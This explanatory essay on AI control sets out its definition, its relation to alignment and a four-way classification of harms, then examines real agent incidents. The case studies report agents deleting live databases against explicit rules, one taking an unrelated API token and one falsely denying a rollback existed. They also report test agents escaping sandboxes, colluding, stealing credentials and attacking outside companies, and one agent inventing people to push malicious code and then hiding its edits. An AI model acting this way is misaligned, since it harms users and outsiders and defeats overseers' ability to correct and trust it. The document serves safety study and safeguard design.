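# Kinds of control over AI systems: which threat each addresses and what each is meant to guarantee

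## What it means for an AI system to be controlled

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to get useful work out of an AI system without relying on the system to behave well. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has since recommended a development programme that includes AI control systems, and Google DeepMind has described control as a second line of defence in case a model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

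Most of this work concerns AI agents, which take actions rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, take actions on the web or hand part of the job to other agents. AI companies already use agents in their own research, and CSET points out that these agents may have privileged access to sensitive systems.

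Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it is "unable to cause damage even if it is egregiously misaligned". An older Redwood Research essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, requires only that the AI be unable to cause unacceptably bad outcomes. That definition seems more workable, since an AI that could do no damage at all could hardly do any work.

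To show that an agent is controlled, evaluators assume that it has terrible goals and check whether the safeguards would still hold. They don't need to find out what its goals actually are. Redwood borrows this approach from computer security. A company that takes security seriously can't prove that every employee is loyal, so it limits the damage a few disloyal employees could do.

### Control and alignment

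Grace Kind (2025), in *A Three-Facet Framework for AI Alignment*, illustrates the difference between control and alignment with a simple example. A user asks a capable agent to make money by trading shares, but the agent instead tries to send the money in the user's bank account to another account. The agent is misaligned whether or not the transfer succeeds, but it is controlled only if something stops the transfer.

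Alignment, then, is work on what the system tries to do, and control is work on what happens if it tries the wrong thing. Redwood's main worry is a model that schemes, that is, one that conceals its aims and picks its actions to improve its chances of eventually seizing power. A scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both defences fail, which makes the risk a product of two factors:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(the model schemes) × P(it succeeds, given that it schemes)

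Alignment research tries to shrink the first factor and control research the second. Suppose a company puts the chance of scheming at 10% and the chance that a schemer would get past the safeguards at 1%. The overall risk is then 0.1%. *Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, splits the problem similarly: an actor needs both the capability and the disposition to cause a catastrophe on purpose, and control raises the capability an AI would need. Nick Bostrom earlier drew a similar distinction between limiting what a system can do and shaping its goals.

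Redwood treats control as a separate project, even though a well-aligned system would not need it, mostly because alignment is hard to verify by testing. A model may behave well because a tester is watching, and Redwood knew of no technique that could rule this out. Evaluations of control therefore use a different kind of evidence. A red team, a group of people whose job is to attack, looks for the most harmful strategies the model could follow, and the evaluators estimate how often those strategies would succeed. The result depends on what the model can do, regardless of its inclinations.

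The advantage is only partial, because the red team has to be at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be, and the measurements have to stay accurate even if the model deliberately performs below its ability. Casper and colleagues report that some frontier models can now recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly. This affects alignment tests most directly, since they depend on natural behaviour, but a model that hides its abilities could also mislead a control test.

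The meaning of "control" has changed, which causes some confusion in older texts. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) recalls originally using "the AI control problem", after Bostrom, for the whole difficulty of an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment was one approach to that problem, avoiding the difference in the first place. It excluded other approaches, such as Christiano's example of putting the AI "in a really secure box". Redwood now uses "control" for roughly the approaches that Christiano set aside.

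Broader meanings remain in use. The glossary of the Singapore Consensus defines control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired, and doesn't assume that the system is working against anyone. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) treat control as the developers' ability to predict and steer a system, and they conclude that alignment with the developers is sufficient for control but not necessary. Alignment is not sufficient for control in Redwood's sense, because a perfectly aligned agent with unlimited access to the bank account *could* still empty the account if it tried. Both claims are reasonable because they are about different properties.

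Kind also distinguishes three facets of what people mean when they ask whether a system is aligned: control, intent alignment and values alignment. Intent alignment, a term she takes from Christiano, means that the system is trying to do what the user wants. The trading agent has it if it makes trades in order to earn money, even if it loses money, and lacks it if it reports successful trades that never took place. Christiano defines intent alignment by motive rather than competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Values alignment means that the system refuses to do what people widely regard as morally unacceptable. For example, an agent with this property doesn't trade on non-public information it comes across, even when it sees that it could profit by doing so.

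For Kind, these are matters of degree, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. They can also conflict. If the user wants the agent to trade on inside information, the agent can't both do what the user wants and refuse to do wrong. A fraudster's perfectly obedient agent is fully intent-aligned. Whether it is controlled is harder to answer, because the outcome is acceptable to the fraudster but not to the people they defraud. The definition needs to specify to whom an outcome must be unacceptable.

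### What a claim of control has to specify

A claim that an AI agent is controlled is incomplete unless it specifies, among other things, whom the control protects. In the trading example, that is the user. Redwood's examples of unacceptable outcomes are a model copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company and a model hacking the company's data centre, so the control there protects the developer. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on loss of control seldom establish what control is. They argue that control is always relative to someone, since one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Their concept of control is wider than Redwood's, meaning people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, but the point also applies to Redwood's.

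A guarantee also has to state whose intentions it protects against. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes the usual division of AI disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI did, and in an accident nobody in charge wanted it, but somebody or something erred. For example, requiring the user to approve every transfer to a new account is decent protection against an agent that steals, but it doesn't stop a user who is paying an accomplice, since that user will approve the payment.

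Saying that an AI "wants" something is imprecise, and Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. This is less of a problem for Redwood's definition than for most, because an evaluator does not need to decide whether a system has aims to work out what would happen if it pursued a harmful one.

Somebody also has to decide where to draw the line between bad outcomes, such as a losing trade, and unacceptable ones, such as an empty account. Redwood wants control to ensure that a scheming model will not cause a catastrophe before its developers catch it, so an attempt that they detect and stop counts as a success. Redwood reasons that once a model is caught, everyone can see that something is seriously wrong, and shutting the system down becomes much more likely.

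The assumption about ability will probably go out of date fastest. Safeguards are sufficient only relative to what the system can do, and Redwood says its approach will not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. Redwood hopes that companies will reach models that are useful enough to help make later ones safer, and dangerous enough to need controlling, before they reach models that nobody can control. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers dispute whether safety measures can ever be sufficient for highly capable systems.

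METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long the same work takes people. Its original analysis had that length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is uneven, however. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for control in particular, because control was supposed to be the property one could establish by measuring abilities.

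The last element is the degree of confidence. If a control evaluation puts the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe at under 1%, Redwood thinks the actual chance is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the red team may have missed an attack or misjudged the model's abilities. In the illustration above, where the chance of scheming was 10%, this correction raises the overall risk from 0.1% to between 0.5% and 2%. Although the correction is a judgement rather than a measurement, it suggests that developers should not simply copy the evaluation's figure into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

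### Kind's four subtypes

In *Subtypes of Control in AI Alignment* (February 2025), Kind observes that Redwood's definition suggests a user who deploys a powerful system and wants to be safe from it, but other situations also fit the definition. She therefore classifies cases by two of these specifications, who suffers the harm (the user or other people) and whether the user intended it. The table gives an example of how control fails in each of the four cases. The bank transfer is Kind's own example of harm to the user against the user's wishes, and the other three examples extend her trading agent to the remaining cases.

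| | Harm to the user | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Against the user's wishes ("unintentional") | Subtype A: the agent sends the user's savings to an outside account. | Subtype B: told only to make money, the agent spreads false rumours about a company, and other investors lose theirs. |
| At the user's direction ("intentional") | Subtype C: a user bent on self-ruin tells the agent to gamble away everything they own, and it does. | Subtype D: a user tells the agent to swindle other investors, and it does. |

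Kind calls harm "unintentional" when the user did not intend it, even if the AI did. An agent that plots for weeks to empty the account causes unintentional harm, because the user never wanted it. Kind notes that researchers who speak of scheming models usually have this kind of case in mind. Uuk and colleagues use the word similarly and explain in a footnote that it describes the humans and not the AI.

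Kind calls harm to the user at the user's own direction the most counterintuitive subtype, but includes it because making AI systems less useful for self-destruction may be valuable. She expects harm to others at the user's direction to matter most in the short term, while systems are close to human level, and harm to others against the user's wishes to matter most once systems are superhuman. She doesn't argue for this ordering in detail.

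Kind, an independent writer and researcher, proposed the scheme in a short post on a personal website. Larger documents classify risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and 29 governments back, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control among the malfunctions. Kind's scheme has an advantage because she asks about victims and intentions separately. A suicidal user doesn't fit naturally into a simple division between misuse and malfunction, since that person misuses nothing in the ordinary sense and the system may be doing exactly as asked.

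### Who has a reason to pay for it

Kind also uses the table to predict that those who deploy AI systems will mostly adopt controls that protect themselves, because controls cost money. These are the controls against harm to the user that the user does not want. Deployers have less incentive to prevent harm to outsiders unless the law makes them liable for it. Liability does not help when the user wants the harm, because the control then works against the person deploying the system, so Kind expects such controls to come from someone other than the deployer.

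*Aligned with Whom?* draws a similar distinction, familiar from economics, between direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, and social alignment, which also takes into account the costs the system imposes on others. Solutions to the direct problem focus on more robust implementation. The social problem typically comes from conflicts of interest, which better engineering alone won't resolve.

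Casper and colleagues offer some support for the prediction. They write that researchers had foreseen some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them. CSET's account suggests that Kind may be a little optimistic. An AI company that runs agents in its own research is developer, deployer and user at once, so it has strong selfish reasons to protect itself. But control measures slow the work, take up skilled reviewers' time and use computing power that the company would rather use for its next model. CSET thinks that even such a company may find these measures hard to justify when it is racing others.

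Liability also has a practical weakness, because the injured party has to find out whom to hold liable. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it for everyone else. That company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it. Until somebody can trace an agent to its owner, liability gives the owner little reason to be careful.

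In Kind's argument, "outside" can mean a company as well as the state. Her post treats the deployer and the user as one person, which fits a firm running its own agent but not a company that sells a chatbot to the public. That company is separate from its users and can refuse their requests. Uuk and colleagues make the point in terms of alignment, noting that a model that follows its developers' intentions may reject a user's instruction, so the developers keep their control while the user loses some. Reputation and law are the obvious reasons for a developer to want this.

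### Where the scheme runs short

Kind herself points out an overlap between the two subtypes in which the user does not want the harm, because a large enough catastrophe hurts the user along with everybody else. The subtypes of deliberate harm can also overlap, since a user can target both themselves and other people in one act. The table's columns are easy to tell apart for small incidents, but they are hardly distinct for the disasters that worry Redwood most.

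Kind's table leaves out the developer, both as a victim and as a wrongdoer. A model that copies its own weights out of the company harms the company. If the company was running the model itself, the table lists this as harm to the user. If a customer was running it, the same theft becomes harm to "other people", although the safeguards and the party who must pay for them are the same. A developer that builds a system to exploit its own customers doesn't fit in the bottom row, because only the user's intention counts there. The harm would have to be listed as "unintentional", even though the developer intended it.

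Outside attackers raise a similar difficulty. *Who Owns This Agent?* also sorts harm by the intention of the agent's operator, but then divides failures under a well-meaning operator by their source. The agent may misread its goal, the operator may configure it badly, or the environment may contain text with instructions that redirect the agent when it reads them. Kind's top row groups all of these with the scheming model.

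The difference between these cases matters in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm, though a share of disclosed incidents doesn't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The registry includes 92 safety failures with no adversary, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test for agents, begin with an attacker. A developer could therefore do very well on such a test and learn nothing about failures that occur without an attacker. Redwood's worst-case assumption partly addresses these failures, since safeguards that would stop a determined agent will often stop a clumsy one. But a safeguard designed to spot concealment may do little about an irreversible mistake that the agent makes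 openly.

Kind's table has another gap, which shows up in a scenario Grace described about four years earlier when criticising the usual categories of misuse, misalignment and accident. She thinks a likely route to bad outcomes is that AI gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that those people don't own or don't care about. Kind has a row for harm that the user opposes and a row for harm that the user orders, but the user in Grace's scenario asked for something else and doesn't care about the damage to others. Stretching "against the user's wishes" to cover this case would weaken the argument about incentives, because a user who doesn't mind the harm won't report it or pay to prevent it.

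The table also leaves out speed and scale. A single transfer that empties an account belongs in the same cell as a thousand slightly bad trades that empty it over a year, although a block on large transfers would stop only the first. Redwood's distinction between high-stakes and diffuse control covers this difference. The table also doesn't show whether people could still correct the system afterwards, which is central to most accounts of loss of control.

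The point at which a safeguard acts is also missing. The Singapore Consensus is organised around it: assessing risks, building the system, controlling it after deployment, and preparing society for the failures that get through. To protect other investors from the rumour-spreading agent, a developer might train it not to lie, withhold its access to social media, have its messages checked before they go out, or arrange for a quick public correction. All four fall under the same category, harm to others against the user's wishes. Only withholding access and checking messages are control in Redwood's sense, and the correction comes after the investors have read the rumour.

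## Harm to the user against the user's wishes: a coding agent deletes a database

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted its user's live database. He had not asked for this and was the one harmed, which puts it in the first cell of Kind's table, harm to the user against the user's wishes. The case is well documented because he described it publicly as it happened and his company later published an account.

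### Replit's agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who build software businesses. He was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions. According to SaaStr, after he had used it for more than 100 hours over nine days, the agent deleted a database that held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

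Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. SaaStr puts most of the blame on the application using a single database for both testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realised. Any experiment the agent ran was therefore on the real records.

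The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so it may have been mistaken. If Lemkin had believed the false statement, it would have done more lasting damage than the deletion, which could be reversed.

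Within three days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would give each application separate databases for development and live use, and restrict the agent to the development database by default. Replit would also make data easier to restore, let the agent consult the internal documentation, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit released the database separation first as a beta and was to compensate Lemkin. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

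### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later something similar happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. It was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but the volume held the live database.

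In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder's account of the incident, Crane says the agent had no key for the deletion, so it took an API token (a digital key that lets one program send commands to another) from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and the most recent other copy was three months old.

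The next day, a Saturday, people turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware).

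Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program through the API took effect immediately. The API deletion also made the backups appear unavailable, although Railway keeps additional disaster backups off site. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now delays the deletion of backups too.

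In both cases, the agent broke the user's written rules during a task that did not call for any deletion, and the user got the data back. But Replit had given its agent access to the live data from the start, whereas the PocketOS agent searched for a key. Lemkin had a working rollback that the agent said didn't exist, while Crane could not restore the data himself and had to wait for Railway. The PocketOS deletion also harmed rental firms and their customers, who had not chosen to use an agent, so Kind's cell describes only part of the harm.

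Vanlightly describes another case from the same month as the Replit incident, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure.

### Rules, permissions, logs and backups

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) provides a vocabulary for what went wrong. It proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware up to law and society, so that researchers can specify where in a system a safeguard acts. It also sorts safeguards by function, using four terms common in auditing and management. Directive controls guide behaviour towards a desired outcome, preventive controls stop an unwanted event, detective controls identify it when it happens, and corrective controls repair the damage.

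| Function | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | What a working safeguard would guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive (rules) | Present: a freeze and eleven warnings, which the agent broke | Present: a rule against destructive commands, which the agent broke | Nothing by itself; at best, fewer attempts |
| Preventive (permissions) | Missing: the agent could write to the live database | Missing: the token covered the whole account, and the API asked for no confirmation | The agent cannot delete live data, provided the barrier covers every route to it |
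| Detective (logs and review) | Weak: Lemkin noticed the loss but had to question the agent about it | Weak: Crane noticed within minutes, which was too late to stop it | Somebody finds out while repair is still possible |
| Corrective (backups and rollback) | Present, though the agent denied it | Weak: no undo through the API, and backups that seemed to have gone | The data come back, up to a stated age and after a stated delay |

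Both users relied mainly on rules, the one function that carries no guarantee. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Such rules may still prevent many accidents. People rarely post about an agent observing a code freeze, so these two incidents show that rules sometimes fail, but not how often they work.

A preventive measure supports a much firmer claim because it limits what the agent can do. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database, and a customer can test this by telling the agent to try.

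Detection matters most when the only other source is the agent's own report. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database. Crane asked his agent for an explanation and received a list of the rules it had broken, which he presents as a confession. Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, suggests that the right question would get the agent to confess to something it hadn't done. Although the list is decent evidence of which rules the agent had been given, it is poor evidence of why the agent broke them. A log that the agent cannot edit would at least show what it did.

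Corrective measures have time limits. Replit lets customers restore a live database to an earlier point within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on what they pay. Railway's undo expires after 48 hours, so a customer who notices a deletion on the third day needs another copy. Even a perfect backup would not have undone the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday morning.

### Oversight without control

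According to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing about it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's work, through fixed limits or a person who can step in. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it has some control to act through, and Crane's had none.

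The distinction between control and oversight is partly a choice. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line that ends with a human inspector. If the inspector counts as part of the system, the system has a control. If not, the inspector provides oversight of a production process that has already gone wrong. They want companies to state which view they take, because it affects how people manage the factory line.

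Their concept of control is broader than Redwood's because it deliberately includes ordinary failures in simple systems as well as attempts at subversion. It also counts the instructions a developer writes into a model's prompt as a control, and if somebody gets round them, it treats the control as having failed rather than as never having existed. By that standard PocketOS had a control over its agent, but by Redwood's it had none, since a written rule does nothing to stop an agent that is trying to break it. Redwood's standard seems the right one for claims about what an agent *cannot* do.

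Human approval is the safeguard most likely to be stated but not enforced. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without his approval, but nothing blocked its commands until he gave it. The requirement was only another instruction, and the agent didn't follow it or the others. Crane proposes that destructive commands require a confirmation the agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message.

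Users can turn off even a real approval step. According to The Daily WTF, Cursor promises in its documentation that a human will approve every action an agent takes through another company's tools, but users can exempt tools by adding them to a list. The Daily WTF counts the PocketOS team among those who turn such protections off. Such approval might not have caught this deletion anyway, since the agent sent its command directly to Railway's API.

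Manheim and Homewood add problems that remain even when every control is switched on. Some human overseers are there only as a formality, in a system that wasn't designed to respect their judgement. Others tire of alerts or can't react before the harm happens, and nine seconds leaves little time. Manheim and Homewood also argue that reviewing an AI's code changes in real time isn't meaningful, because even the developers of a complex system often don't know what a change will do.

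They suggest a rough measure of whether supervision works:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers see 90% of what an agent does, recognise 80% of the harmful actions among those, and can undo half of the ones they recognise. They repair 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, of the harmful actions. A reliable undo would double this to 72% without closer monitoring. At PocketOS the weak factor was remediation, so more vigilance from Crane would have changed very little.

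### Least privilege, and proposing without applying

Least privilege is the security rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task requires. Replit's agent needed to change test data but could also change live data. The PocketOS token was needed to add and remove web domains but could also delete volumes.

Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault the second one was. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens and that every token had full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but concedes that the way Railway issued tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. A token for managing live web addresses has to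 reach the live project. If the database sat in the same project, a token limited to that project might well have allowed the same deletion.

The rule also applies to what an agent can find, because a key in a readable file is in effect a permission, whatever its owner meant it for. Railway's newer connection for AI tools leaves no tokens on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach. Abdelwahab says the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if none of those tools can do serious damage and the agent has no other way in, and the PocketOS agent got in by going around the routes Railway had designed.

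Some tasks require dangerous changes, and the usual safeguard is to separate proposing a change from applying it. Replit's agent can now change the structure of the development database freely. When the user publishes the application, the platform works out what would change in the live database, flags anything that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy, and applies the changes only once the user approves. Railway has a similar feature, which collects changes into a list for the customer to review before any take effect.

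Something other than the agent has to enforce the separation, or it guarantees nothing. Crane recalls that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. An agent had deleted files and shut down processes after the user told it to run nothing. The person approving also has to understand the proposal. This is easier for databases than for most software, because almost anyone can understand a warning that a change will delete the customer table, which is not true of a list of 400 altered lines of code.

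### What withheld permissions cost

Replit's safeguards now cause its customers small inconveniences. If a live record contains a mistake, the agent can look at a copy of the data but can't correct the record, so the customer has to open the database and edit it by hand. Many people choose vibe coding because they don't know how to work with a database. Madden, who writes for the database company Prisma, objects to this whole approach, arguing that managing a database is hard, that people ought to be able to hand the job to an agent, and that the disasters are failures of the tools rather than of the agents. Prisma sells such tools, but the objection has some force, since an agent that is barred from live data can't manage it.

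Approvals interrupt the developer, and too many of them can reduce safety. A developer who has to confirm fifty harmless actions a day will start confirming without reading, or exempt the tool from approval.

Making an action reversible is usually less of a burden than having the agent refuse it or wait for approval. With Railway's 48-hour delay, an agent can still delete a volume when the job calls for it. The drawbacks are some extra storage and a wait for anyone who wants the data gone immediately. Developers could make as many actions reversible as they can, and keep refusals and approvals for the rest. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses of AI need no supervision because a failure would do so little harm, if the developer argues for this rather than assuming it. Work on a test database with a working rollback could reasonably qualify.

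### An overeager agent and a hostile one

Neither agent seems to have intended to harm its user. The evidence is weak, because it consists largely of the agents' own explanations, and SaaStr accuses Replit's agent of trying to conceal what it had done. But neither deletion gave the agent any obvious advantage, and overeagerness explains both well enough.

The same command to Railway would have done the same damage if the agent had been hostile. Motive does affect which safeguards are enough, because a hostile agent looks for gaps that an overeager one would find only by accident. Separate databases protect against both kinds of agent as long as the agent can't reach the live database. If its password is in a forgotten file, they protect only against an agent that doesn't search. The PocketOS agent searched without being hostile, which is a practical argument for Redwood's worst-case assumption.

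The two cases differ most in how much backups help. When an agent deletes everything in nine seconds, the user notices and tries to restore the data. A hostile agent could introduce errors gradually, until the last clean copy was older than the 7 or 28 days of backups that Replit keeps. It could also leak data instead of deleting it. Replit's agent can still read a copy of the live data for most applications, and a rollback wouldn't undo a leak. Replit promises that the agent won't alter live data, which addresses Lemkin's problem but doesn't prevent leaks.

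A hostile agent would also undermine reviews that depend on its description of its own work. It would choose the description most likely to win approval, whereas an overeager agent may only describe a change wrongly. Replit's publishing step is less vulnerable to this because the platform, rather than the agent, generates the warning about lost data.

SaaStr recommends that companies start agents on minimal permissions and extend them as the agents prove reliable. Most employers treat new recruits the same way. This works reasonably well against carelessness, because a careless agent will probably make some of its mistakes while it can still do little harm. It could backfire against a hostile agent, which would have good reason to work faultlessly until it had the access it wanted.

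## Harm to outsiders that nobody asked for: test agents enter real systems

Between July and October 2026, several incidents came to light in which AI agents harmed, or tried to harm, people and companies that had no connection with whoever was running them. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in April 2026 had at least chosen PocketOS as a supplier. Nobody had asked for the harm in the later incidents, so they belong in the second cell of Kind's table, harm to other people against the user's wishes. Most of these incidents happened while a developer or an outside evaluator was testing how well a model could attack computer systems. Developers run such tests before a release to find out which safeguards the model will need.

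### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents' only route to the internet was a package manager that OpenAI hosted itself, which could download software for them to install.

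According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in the package manager and used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately. The first message dates from 12 May, during training, and the first internet access from 26 May. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the package manager until it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for, and on 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

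Some agents then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for answers to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. Over the following days they spread to dozens of these servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, as well as credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's figures in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

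Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

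The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most of them had already got the flag by cheating, but they believed the grading program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases from 141,006 test runs. Anthropic disclosed a fourth on 9 September. The same partner company, Irregular, had built all the tests. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

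In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database. In another case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records. In a third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

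Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found the first three cases the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The oldest of these cases dated from April.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The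 maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, because a capable human attacker would have it too, so no agent had escaped. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI published its account a week later.

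### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reports milder cases. They include submitting a sensitive form on a real website and accessing data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

The best-known case, which did not involve hacking, began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a real killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records showed the tip marked as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police.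 The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

### What isolation was meant to guarantee

Isolation is meant to guarantee that nothing an agent does in a test reaches anyone outside it, no matter what the agent attempts or why. The hacking tests depended heavily on this guarantee because the testers had switched off the filters that stop released models from attacking computer systems, so that they could measure everything a model could do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

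| Incident | Internet access intended? | What failed | Who noticed first | Time from the act to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | The one permitted opening, and the handling of early warnings | Hugging Face | 10 days from the first code run there until OpenAI named itself |
| Anthropic's four cases | No | A connection that nobody had checked | Anthropic, searching old records | At least three months for the oldest of the first three, over seven for the fourth |
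| AISI's hacking challenge | Yes | No limits on how agents used the internet, and no live monitoring | AISI | 10 days |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Yes, the task used live pages | Nothing kept the model from submitting the form | Anthropic | 83 days |

The guarantee depends first on the barrier existing. In Anthropic's cases there was no barrier, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. This was probably the easiest failure to prevent, since somebody could have checked by trying to open a public website from the test machine.

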